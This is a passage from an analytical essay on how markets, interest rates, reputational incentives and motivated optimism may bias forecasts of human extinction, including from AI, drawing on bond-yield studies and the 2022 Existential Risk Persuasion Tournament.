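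### Why nobody corrects a price that is too high

Locking up money until the date can also push prices too high. Suppose a ten-year extinction contract costs 5 cents and pays $1. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible should want to sell it. To guarantee payment, the market holds the full $1 until the contract ends, so the seller adds 95 cents to the buyer's 5. If the world survives, the seller gets the $1, a gain of 5 cents on 95, or about 0.5 per cent a year. An ordinary savings account may pay more, so people who think the price is too high may still not sell.

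Let q be the price of the contract. A seller who would otherwise save the money compares $1 at the end with (1 − q)(1 + r)ᵀ. Selling is worthwhile only if

q > 1 − 1 / (1 + r)ᵀ

The seller's credence does not appear here because, if everybody dies, the seller loses the savings as well as the contract. Caplan's credence did not matter for the same reason. The table gives the lowest price such a seller would accept, assuming the market pays no interest on the money it holds.

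| Length of the contract | Lowest selling price if savings earn 2% | Lowest selling price if savings earn 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 5 years | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| 10 years | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| 50 years | 62.8% | 85.9% |

A ten-year contract could therefore trade at 15 per cent even if every trader thought extinction impossible. People with a k of zero will not hold it until the end at any positive price, but a few buyers who want to make a point, or who hope to resell at a higher price, could keep the price above what anyone believes. Prices in a thin market can settle almost anywhere between zero and the limits in the table. The organisers could remove most of this distortion by paying a market rate of interest on the money they hold.

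### What interest rates say about doom

If many people expected extinction, they would want to save less and spend more now, as the person with $600,000 did. Borrowers would compete for fewer savings, and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term real interest rates to find out whether investors expect AI to transform or end human life. This method doesn't require anyone to collect a payout after extinction. A k of zero, which makes an extinction contract worthless, also makes saving less attractive and so should raise the interest rate.

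A simplified version of their equation gives the size of the effect. Suppose people expect their consumption to stay the same. Let β be how much they value wellbeing next year relative to this year, and let h be the chance of extinction in any year. They are content with their level of saving when

1 = β · (1 − h) · (1 + r)

If the real interest rate would be 2 per cent without existential risk, a yearly risk of h raises it to 1.02 / (1 − h) − 1. A yearly risk of 3.3 per cent, which adds up to 35 per cent over 13 years, raises the rate to 5.5 per cent, the rate in the Caplan bet. If everyone had put the risk over those 13 years at 35 per cent, the bet would have been an ordinary loan at the market rate.

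Expecting prosperity raises real interest rates, just as expecting doom does, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Chow and colleagues calculate that, under common assumptions, consumption growth of 1 per cent a year implies a real interest rate of 2 per cent, while growth of 30 per cent implies a rate of 31 per cent. A high rate could therefore reflect either expectation, but a low rate is evidence against both. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, they advised readers to borrow while rates were low, which is in effect a prepaid bet against the whole market.

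The same equation gives a rough upper limit on the extinction risk that investors expected. The ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. If extinction risk were the only reason for a positive rate, the yearly risk would be just under 1.6 per cent, or 15 per cent over the decade. Any expected growth or ordinary impatience would lower this estimate. However, other forces can hold rates down, so investors may have expected a higher risk. Chow and colleagues mention ageing populations and longer retirements. People also save more when they are uncertain about their future income.

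The evidence that people respond to danger in this way is better for individuals than for whole countries. Chow and colleagues review studies from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and also after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s found a suggestive link between greater fear of nuclear war and lower national saving, but 19 countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

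Some readers of the original post doubted that anyone would behave this way. They compared people who expect doom to card players in a losing position, who do best to assume that the next card will save them. The comparison is right about savings, which matter only if humanity survives. But people enjoy money spent today either way, so a lower chance of survival still makes saving less attractive.

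Doubts about the growth half of the argument are more serious. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss the related possibility that AI keeps creating new goods that people want money for, so extra money stays valuable however rich they become. Growth would then not raise interest rates, but extinction risk still would. Chow and colleagues also find that changes in expected growth account for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real interest rates. If so much else moves interest rates, a small change in the expected risk of extinction would be very hard to detect.

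### Bond markets and new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines changes in the yields on American government bonds, meaning the yearly return to investors who buy them, around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. If investors took each release as a sign that doom or abundance was closer, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

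Using a standard model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected yearly growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The extreme outcome can be human extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs more money. Andrews and Farboodi assume, as in the argument about bets, that investors place no value on payouts after extinction. Since money would also be worthless in such a rich economy, the two outcomes affect bond prices in the same way.

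They also explain how an observer could rule out both outcomes as the cause of a price change. Suppose two assets pay out on the same date and cost 80 and 40 cents today. If investors come to see an additional 10 per cent chance of extinction before that date, the prices fall to 72 and 36 cents, and the first asset still costs twice as much as the second. A change in the ratio must therefore come from beliefs about worlds in which money still has value.

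Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, doubts that the technology itself explains the falls in yields. The paper also covers open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a closed model but rose by about as much around the typical release of an open one. Across all 47 models, the average effect was close to zero. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved in much the same way for both kinds, so a change in expected doom does not easily explain the difference. Investors might expect open models to spread the profits more widely, or the release dates might have coincided with other news.

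Björkegren also adds up the estimates in the first version (2025) of Andrews and Farboodi's study. Together, the releases of 2023 and 2024 would have lowered the yearly probability that investors assigned to doom or bliss by three percentage points, so that probability must have started at 3 per cent or more, which is at least 26 per cent over a decade. This is hard to reconcile with a real interest rate of 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, unless other forces were holding the rate down considerably.

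Other explanations for falling yields do not involve beliefs about extinction. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions the conclusion that investors had become gloomier about growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's summary of this line of research, good news about AI may make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. AI may also enrich households that save a large share of their income, and these households then buy more bonds.

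Rising rates would be just as ambiguous. In the model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth because it will determine their share of the gains from future AI. This competition alone raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it, although nobody in the model expects to die. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not showing up in interest rates. By September, long-term yields had reached their highest levels for several years, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Commentators partly blamed the large number of bonds that companies were selling to pay for AI,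 because these bonds compete with government bonds for investors' money. Such borrowing can raise yields even if nobody changes their estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Extinction risk as impatience

Someone who borrows heavily may expect the world to end, or may just be impatient. Growiec and Prettner treat the expectation of extinction as one source of impatience. In their model, a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent makes people discount the future by an extra 1 per cent a year. The total discount rate alone doesn't show how much of it comes from fear of extinction, and the other sources are large and variable. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average, while economists studying whole economies typically use a figure of around 5 per cent. If fear of extinction added only one or two points,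 the effect would be too small to detect among differences of that size.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction are less willing to invest in preventing it, which they call a paradox. Recognising the risk makes people more impatient, so they are less willing to invest in projects whose benefits come far in the future. This is compatible with the dead-anyway effect, under which people in greater danger will pay more for safety, because that effect concerns a single danger, and someone who escapes it can expect to go on living. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the danger returns every year.

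The paradox holds when a project lowers the yearly risk of extinction by a fixed amount. If each year of human life is worth one unit, and humanity faces the same extinction risk M every year, the expected value of the future is 1 / M. Lowering the yearly risk from 1 to 0.9 per cent raises this value from 100 to 111. Lowering it from 2 to 1.9 per cent raises it only from 50 to 52.6, because humanity will probably not last long enough to benefit much. The result reverses when a project brings the risk down to a fixed level. Reducing the risk to 0.5 per cent is worth 100 units if it starts at 1 per cent and 150 units if it starts at 2. Growiec and Prettner allow for a similar exception, suggesting that people would support prevention if they were convinced it would lower the risk.

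## Reputation, track records and what experts say

Most experts who give a probability of extinction never bet on it. They give it in a survey, on a panel or to a journalist, and they mainly risk their reputation. Like money, a good reputation is useless to an expert once everybody is dead. The argument about bets therefore also applies to experts who want to be proved right later, provided their audience will judge them by what happens.

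### When the audience dies too

Suppose an optimist gives a low probability of extinction by some date and a pessimist gives a higher one. There are four possible results.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Looks right and gains standing | Looks wrong, but nobody remains to notice |
| Pessimist | Looks alarmist and loses standing | Looks right, but nobody remains to give credit |

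Experts who care only about their later standing can ignore extinction when they forecast, because neither an optimist nor a pessimist gains or loses anything if it happens. If humanity survives, the optimist does better, however likely extinction was. These experts therefore do best by reporting a zero probability of extinction, as does a forecaster with a k of zero.

The logarithmic score shows roughly how much is at stake between forecasts of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, which are close to what specialists and superforecasters, respectively, gave for AI in the extinction tournament. Scores nearer to zero are better.

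| Outcome | Score for 3% | Score for 0.38% | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | −0.030 | −0.004 | Optimist by 0.027 |
| Extinction | −3.51 | −5.57 | Pessimist by 2.07 |

If the true probability is 3 per cent, the pessimist's expected lead is

0.03 × 2.07 − 0.97 × 0.027 = 0.036

The logarithmic rule therefore gives the better forecast a higher expected score, as a proper rule should. But nobody would be alive to award the 2.07 points. If forecasts are scored only when people survive, the pessimist trails by an expected 0.97 × 0.027, or 0.026, despite having given exactly the right probability.

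A sensible audience would learn very little about which forecaster to trust from humanity's survival. The optimist gave survival a probability of 99.62 per cent and the pessimist 97 per cent, so the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is only 1.03. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should favour the optimist by 50.7 per cent to 49.3 after humanity survives. Humanity would have to survive about 87 separate dangers, each with forecasts like these, before the evidence favoured the optimist by ten to one.

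Experts also gain little by understating a risk they consider small. An expert who puts the risk at 3 per cent but forecasts zero improves their score by only 0.03 if humanity survives. Raising a forecast of an ordinary event from 60 to 70 per cent improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens. An expert who answers many questions can therefore improve their track record far more by working on the ordinary ones. The temptation to understate is much stronger for an expert who puts the risk at 50 per cent, because forecasting zero would improve their score by 0.69 if humanity survives.

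Real audiences may penalise warnings of extinction more heavily than the logarithmic score does. If people treat survival as proof that everyone who warned of extinction was wrong, even an expert who put the risk at 3 per cent could lose some credibility. After a disaster with many survivors, however, a pessimistic expert would be alive to receive credit for the warning and might become famous. The reputational argument therefore applies to extinction and near extinction, and experts have little reputational reason to understate the risk of lesser catastrophes.

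### How honest pessimists lose influence

Forecasts can become too optimistic even when everyone reports their beliefs honestly. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that traders in a betting market lose money if they overestimate a lethal risk, but those who underestimate it don't lose money until the disaster happens, when it is too late.

The effect can be large even if money is worth the same in every outcome. Suppose the true risk of a lethal event is 1 per cent a year, which a pessimist puts at 3 per cent and an optimist at 0.1 per cent, and the two start with equal wealth. Each year, each bets a share of their wealth equal to their credence on the event and the rest against it, which is the best policy for someone with logarithmic utility. The price of a contract on the event is then the average of their credences, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 1.55 per cent. After 50 years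 without the event, the optimist owns 81 per cent of the money and the price has fallen to 0.64 per cent. The price is now below the true risk, although both traders have always bet according to their beliefs.

If the event were survivable and could happen repeatedly, the pessimist would come out ahead. Over 99 years without the event, the pessimist's wealth falls by a factor of about 18 relative to the optimist's, but a single occurrence multiplies that relative wealth by 30. If the event is extinction, the pessimist never receives that gain. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* therefore suggests markets in survivable near misses.

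Something similar could happen to reputations. Journalists may stop calling an expert whose warnings have come to nothing, and funders may turn to someone more optimistic. The experts who remain prominent would then be more optimistic on average, even if none of them had changed a forecast to please anyone. Asking them privately would not produce higher risk estimates, because they would already be saying what they think. But an expert who had lowered a public estimate to protect their reputation might well give a higher one anonymously.

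Self-selection may make the average expert more pessimistic. People who consider a danger grave are more likely to spend a career studying it than people who consider it negligible. Optimists may do better among people who have issued forecasts for decades, but a new field could still consist mostly of pessimists.

### Rewards for raising the alarm

As in a prepaid bet, an expert who gives a frightening forecast can also receive attention, donations and invitations straight away, but loses credibility only later, and only if humanity survives.

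A simple model shows how the two incentives combine. Let p be the expert's credence and r the probability they state. Suppose attention is worth a times r to them, on the same scale as the logarithmic score, and that the score counts only if humanity survives. The expert then maximises

a · r + (1 − p) · ln(1 − r)

The best report is r = 1 − (1 − p) / a, or zero if a is below 1 − p. If a is 1, the reward for alarm cancels the reward for optimism, so the best report equals the expert's credence. For an expert with a credence of 3 per cent, the best report is 11.8 per cent if a is 1.1, and zero if a is 0.95. Small differences in how much experts enjoy attention could therefore produce large differences in the reports of experts who share the same credence.

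Critics point out that people who warn about AI have jobs and status that depend on the risk seeming high. A researcher whose institute exists to prevent a catastrophe would find it awkward to say that the catastrophe is very unlikely. This motive applies whether or not anybody survives to check the forecast, so it could easily outweigh the 0.03 that an expert who believes the risk is 3 per cent would gain by reporting zero.

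The defence is that this argument applies equally to people who say a dangerous technology is safe. Companies that build such a technology profit when the public thinks it is safe, and they have much more money than the people who warn about it. There are also easier ways to become rich or famous than studying human extinction. Researchers may have taken their jobs because they were already worried.

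Both sides describe real incentives, but neither can infer the size of the error from them. We would learn more by comparing what the same experts tell different audiences. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* observes that climate scientists are usually more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. This suggests that the audience matters, although the post reports an impression rather than a measurement. It attributes the difference to the scientists' wish to prevent harm.

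### Warnings that change the outcome

If a frightening forecast persuades people to act, it makes the disaster less likely. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that this puts climate scientists in a difficult position. If nobody cuts emissions, the damage could be severe. But governments are cutting emissions, largely because scientists predicted severe damage, so the worst predictions will probably not come true. If scientists lowered their predictions to account for the cuts, they might remove the worry behind them.

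Such warnings also make track records harder to judge. Suppose a pessimist predicts a disaster and a government prevents it. The pessimist may have done more than anyone to bring that about, but their record looks the same as that of someone who raised a false alarm. Knowing this gives experts who mainly want a good record another reason to keep quiet, though those who mainly want to prevent the disaster have a reason to speak up.

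Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, suspects that forecasters often fail to allow for preventive action. He calls this "sleepwalk bias" because it treats people as if they would sleepwalk into disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. He thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it. An expert with this bias would honestly report too high a probability. However, Schubert's examples are all disasters that did not happen, and they could not have included a case where people sleepwalked into extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

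A forecast that changes the outcome can still be accurate. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent if experts say nothing, and each percentage point in their forecast prompts enough action to reduce the risk by 0.8 points. A forecast of 10 per cent would lower the risk to 2 per cent and so prove too high, but a forecast of about 5.6 per cent would lower the risk to about 5.6 per cent and so prove accurate. A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that such a forecast must exist whenever the risk changes smoothly with the forecast, even if experts forecast many risks at once.

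The commenter adds that if the response to forecasts is abrupt, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once the government has responded to it. Suppose a government cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent when the forecast is 5 per cent or higher, and otherwise does nothing. Any forecast below 5 per cent is then too low, and any other forecast is too high.

The post recommends using conditional forecasts, such as "10 per cent if governments do nothing and 2 per cent if they regulate", to avoid the problem. These would also show why experts disagree. If two experts accept these figures, but one puts the chance of regulation at 90 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, their overall forecasts will be 2.8 and 9.2 per cent. A reader who saw only the overall forecasts might think the experts disagreed about the technology, when they disagree about whether governments will regulate it.

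Conditional forecasts add less to an expert's track record than unconditional ones. If governments regulate, nobody can check the more alarming half of the forecast, which is about what would happen without regulation. Conditional forecasts may also be less persuasive, because people who hear what will happen "if nobody acts" can assume that somebody will.

### Chosen optimism

These incentives can lower an expert's credence only if people can come to believe something partly because believing it benefits them. Economists have modeled how this could happen.

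Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the idea that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who expects to be rich is happier today, even if they turn out to be wrong. But they also make worse decisions, because they must act on the same beliefs they enjoy. In the model, people hold whatever beliefs give them the highest average wellbeing over their lives, counting both effects. Brunnermeier and Parker describe this process as subconscious, so people never notice their own bias.

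The model predicts at least some optimism in most situations, because a slight departure from the best decisions does almost no harm, while even a slight increase in hope is pleasant. In a simplified version, suppose the true risk is 10 per cent and a person underestimates it by d. They gain d in peace of mind and lose 10 × d² through worse decisions. If they underestimate the risk by one percentage point, they gain 0.01 and lose only 0.001. The best compromise is to believe that the risk is 5 per cent. If mistakes did five times as much harm, the best belief would be 9 per cent, and if they did half as much, it would be zero.

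Brunnermeier and Parker cite evidence that people estimate probabilities most optimistically when neither their estimates nor what they say about them affect their payoffs. By contrast, professionals such as weather forecasters and bookmakers are very accurate. On this account, people seem likely to be optimistic about extinction, since most can hardly affect it and an expert who underestimates the risk will not have to face the evidence. An official who sets the prevention budget has more reason to get the probability right, but only if they care about the consequences of a mistake.

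Optimism in the model means expecting good results for oneself, which can require expecting bad news. Brunnermeier and Parker give an example of a market in a risky asset that has a 75 per cent chance of doing well. The traders are identical, but in equilibrium 78 per cent of them put this chance at 82 per cent and buy the asset, while the other 22 per cent put it at 38 per cent and bet against it. The traders who expect a fall enjoy the prospect of profiting from it. Nobody with a k of zero could look forward to profiting from extinction, so only the model's motive for optimism is left. An expert could still look forward to the attention that a warning brings, since it comes before the event.

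The model may also apply to people who create risks. Brunnermeier and Parker describe earlier work by George Akerlof and William Dickens in which workers choose a dangerous industry knowing that they will later persuade themselves it is safe. Once persuaded, they may not invest in safety equipment. Similarly, a scientist who works with dangerous technology might come to believe it is safer than it is, without ever knowingly saying anything false.

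### Denying bad news about death

Kopczuk and Slemrod's *Denial of Death and Economic Behavior* (2005) focuses on fear instead of hope. In its model, a person lives for up to three periods and may receive bad news about their health in the first, which they can then repress. Forgetting the news reduces their fear but makes them too optimistic about how long they will live, so they save too much and are more likely to die without having enjoyed their money.

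Minor reminders of death are the easiest to repress. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has to divide their savings between this period and the next, and has a 20 per cent chance of living to see the next one. If they think the chance is 25 per cent, they save slightly too much and lose 0.004 units of utility. If they think it is 80 per cent, they lose 0.209 units, so a mistake 12 times as large reduces utility by 48 times as much. Now suppose each percentage point of perceived risk causes 0.003 units of fear. Forgetting minor news, and so believing the chance is 25 per cent, spares them 0.015 units of fear, which is much more than the utility they lose. Forgetting serious news, and so believing it is 80 per cent, spares them 0.18 units, which is less than they lose. This person therefore represses minor warnings but accepts a grave diagnosis.

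Kopczuk and Slemrod note that the result can differ if fear grows without limit as death becomes certain. People may then repress both very weak and very strong warnings and accept only those in between. For extinction risk, this would mean ignoring both minor accidents and evidence that extinction is nearly certain.

However, denial does not necessarily make people too optimistic on average. Kopczuk and Slemrod also consider people who know that they tend to forget bad news. When they remember none, they suspect that they may have repressed it. Those who never received bad news therefore become slightly too worried, while those who did repress it remain too hopeful, and the two errors balance. Kopczuk and Slemrod introduced this version partly because surveys show that people predict their own mortality fairly accurately on average. An expert who knows that the subject frightens them could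 also correct for it by raising their estimate of the risk.

The direct evidence for denial is modest. In a survey that Kopczuk and Slemrod cite, people rated statements such as "I always try not to think of death" on a seven-point scale. The average answer was 2.89, where 3 means "mildly disagree". This could mean that people seldom avoid the thought, or that they avoid it so well that they don't notice. Kopczuk and Slemrod suggest that denial might explain why many people have too little life insurance and why wealthy people delay gifts that would save tax. They accept that short-sightedness or a dislike of financial planning could also explain this.

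Wealthy people put off planning for their deaths. In *Bequest and Tax Planning*, Kopczuk found that estates reported on tax returns were 15 to 20 per cent smaller when the owner had died after an illness lasting months or years, and about 5 to 10 per cent smaller after an illness lasting days or weeks. He concludes that medical bills and lost income cannot explain this, and that people started arranging their estates once they knew they were dying. This delay does not show that they had misjudged the probability of dying.

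*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) comes closer to measuring false beliefs. It studies people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. An inexpensive genetic test can tell them for certain whether they will develop it, but few take it before they have symptoms. Those who have not taken it are optimistic about their health and make decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, while people with a confirmed diagnosis behave differently. This fits Brunnermeier and Parker's model, because a person who avoids the test can go on hoping.

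Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, offer another explanation for part of this optimism: the disease damages areas of the brain that people need to recognise their own disabilities. Patients overestimate their own abilities but can judge other people's accurately, and may remain unaware of their symptoms even when they know they carry the gene. Klinowski and Paulsen also point out that in Oster and colleagues' data, the people with the most visible symptoms were the most likely to put their risk at zero. If people were choosing to be optimistic, their optimism should weaken as the evidence becomes overwhelming, so this pattern looks more like an effect of brain damage.

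That explanation does not apply to healthy experts, so the study is weaker evidence about them. Its participants were also judging their own health, whereas an expert on extinction is judging a danger to everybody and has colleagues who will argue with the estimate. But in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, those colleagues have the same reason for optimism, so discussion would not necessarily remove the optimism.

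### Planning as if one will survive

A person can ignore extinction in some decisions without believing it is unlikely. Suppose someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction is choosing between two pension funds. Both will be worthless to them if humanity dies out, so they should pick the fund that is better if humanity survives. The risk of extinction halves the expected value of both funds but doesn't change which is better. The same reasoning applies to choosing between two long training courses whose benefits come only after the date when extinction might occur.

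Planning as if one will survive is a less accurate guide to how much to save. With a 10 per cent credence in extinction between the decades, the person in the earlier example with $600,000 should spend about $316,000 in the first decade, only slightly more than the $300,000 they should spend if sure to survive. With a 99 per cent credence, the figure rises to $594,000. Critics sometimes ask why people who predict doom still pay into a pension. Someone with a 10 per cent credence should save almost as much as someone sure to survive, so their pension is easy to explain. It is much harder to explain why someone who claims to be 99 per cent sure of extinction would save normally, although they may be following habit or trying to look respectable to the people they hope to persuade.

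It is a mistake to plan precautions as if one will survive. Suppose a person thinks a lethal event has a 10 per cent chance of happening, values survival at $1 million and has no use for money after death. By the formula for willingness to pay, they should be willing to pay about $11,000 to reduce the risk by one percentage point. If they plan as if they are certain to survive, they will pay nothing, because they see no danger to reduce.

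Experts may therefore need to plan their own finances on one assumption and report a different probability to the people they advise. Brunnermeier and Parker's model rules this out because it assumes that people act on the same beliefs that comfort them. In practice, an expert who chooses a pension by imagining a safe future may have no difficulty reporting a 10 per cent risk to others. But if years of planning for survival gradually lower the probability they report, decisions about prevention will suffer, because governments need the expert's actual credence to make them.

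## What forecasts and experiments show

If the prospect of death distorts forecasts, people should report lower probabilities of extinction when their payment depends on the outcome than when it does not. The difference should be much smaller for a catastrophe that most people survive.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe before a certain date, including a 3 per cent chance of extinction. Their k is 0.1 if humanity dies out and 1 otherwise. If they receive a flat fee today, they have no financial reason to report anything but 3 and 12 per cent. Under a proper scoring rule that pays after the date, they do best to report 0.31 per cent for extinction, which is about nine tenths lower, and 9.6 per cent for catastrophe, which is only a fifth lower.

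A low forecast alone isn't evidence of this effect, because the forecaster may really believe the risk is low. A proper test would change only how the organisers reward forecasts, and keep the forecasters, timing and question wording the same. To test the argument about reputation, researchers would compare signed forecasts with anonymous ones. Hardly any existing data allows either comparison.

### The tournament of 2022

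The Forecasting Research Institute ran the extinction tournament discussed earlier, formally the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. One of the institute's summaries lists 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists among the 169 participants, while another reverses the two numbers.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes how participants were selected. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as a specialist in AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change. Karger calls this a convenience sample of people who were available and willing, and doesn't claim that they represent experts in general. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where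 existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

The organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. They saw no point in promising someone $10 for being right about 2100. On the long-run questions they therefore asked each participant for three numbers: their own belief, which earned nothing, and predictions of what the superforecasters and the specialists would say, which earned money if they were close. According to Karger, the published long-run results are mainly the unpaid beliefs, although some summaries describe these forecasts as incentivised.

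The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The table also gives the medians for AI, for which the specialists are AI experts.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
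| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Both groups had the same payment scheme, and neither group's pay for the long-run questions depended on whether humanity survived, so the gap between the columns is not evidence that the prospect of death lowers forecasts.

The forecasts of catastrophe count against the idea that superforecasters are so used to being scored that they forecast to earn a reward even when there is none. If they had secretly agreed with the AI experts but answered as if they had a k of zero for extinction and 1 for anything less, they would have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 9.3 per cent. Their median was 2.13 per cent. Even if 55 per cent of the catastrophe risk came from disasters that leave almost nobody alive, as in the Metaculus forecasts, their forecast would have been 5.8 per cent. The superforecasters must therefore have disagreed with the AI experts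 for some other reason as well.

The tournament is slightly more informative about reputation, because participants forecast privately before they discussed the questions in teams. Between the private stage and the end, the median forecast for AI extinction fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and from 6 to 3 per cent among AI experts. Participants may well have lowered their forecasts to avoid looking alarmist once colleagues could see them, but they may also have heard a good argument or read reassuring news, and Karger himself puts little weight on the change. The groups also changed, since 51 per cent of the specialists and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out. Participants also had little reputation to protect within their teams, which one of them remembered as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

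According to the announcement, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Their pay for this skill depended on what the others forecast, not on whether anyone survived, so the prospect of death gave them no reason to lower their own forecasts.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

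The two groups were much closer about the next 1,000 years. Karger says that the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of a set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The sceptics were evidently willing to give a lethal outcome a high probability when they believed it. Karger's explanation is that they expect the danger to arrive later. They may have felt freer to give a high figure because nobody will remember it in 1,000 years, but few of them will be alive in 2100 either, so Karger's explanation is simpler.

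### What the resolved questions add

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about extinction because forecasters wait so long to learn how accurate they were. But by mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall.

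These questions are a useful comparison because nobody's survival depended on the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group assigned to what later happened in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Observed score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
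| Observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the specialists gave them 24.6 per cent, so the superforecasters' odds were about a third of the specialists'. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' odds were about an eighth of the AI experts'. There is a substantial gap even on questions where a winning forecaster would certainly be alive to collect, so at least part of the gap over extinction probably comes from different expectations about AI itself.

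In other fields too, superforecasters expected less change than specialists did. For 2024, their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The habit of expecting little change made superforecasters relatively accurate on climate technology but inaccurate on AI. It would also produce low forecasts of extinction, even if the prospect of death had no effect on them.

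The resolved questions don't show which group is right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation across participants between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-run risk. Individual forecasters also didn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

### How the format changes the answer

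The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Their median estimates were 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time with a list of unlikely events and their known probabilities, such as death by lightning. The medians fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

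The change in format lowered the estimate of total extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. A forecaster who believed the risk was 5 per cent would need a k of about one in 800,000 to report a figure that low. But nothing in the survey changed what money was worth to the respondents or gave them a new reason to hide their beliefs.

Readers of the tournament's announcement argued over the cause. One thought that people associate percentages with everyday events and odds with remote ones, so "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming and "0.1 per cent" sounds safe. Another suspected the examples, which included events much rarer than most people think about. Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list and found some support for the second explanation. Several people chose the lowest probability on offer, whatever it was, and may have meant only that the risk was very small.

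Examples can also improve a forecast. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly one in 50,000. This is only one case, and the institute was still studying whether such examples help on average.

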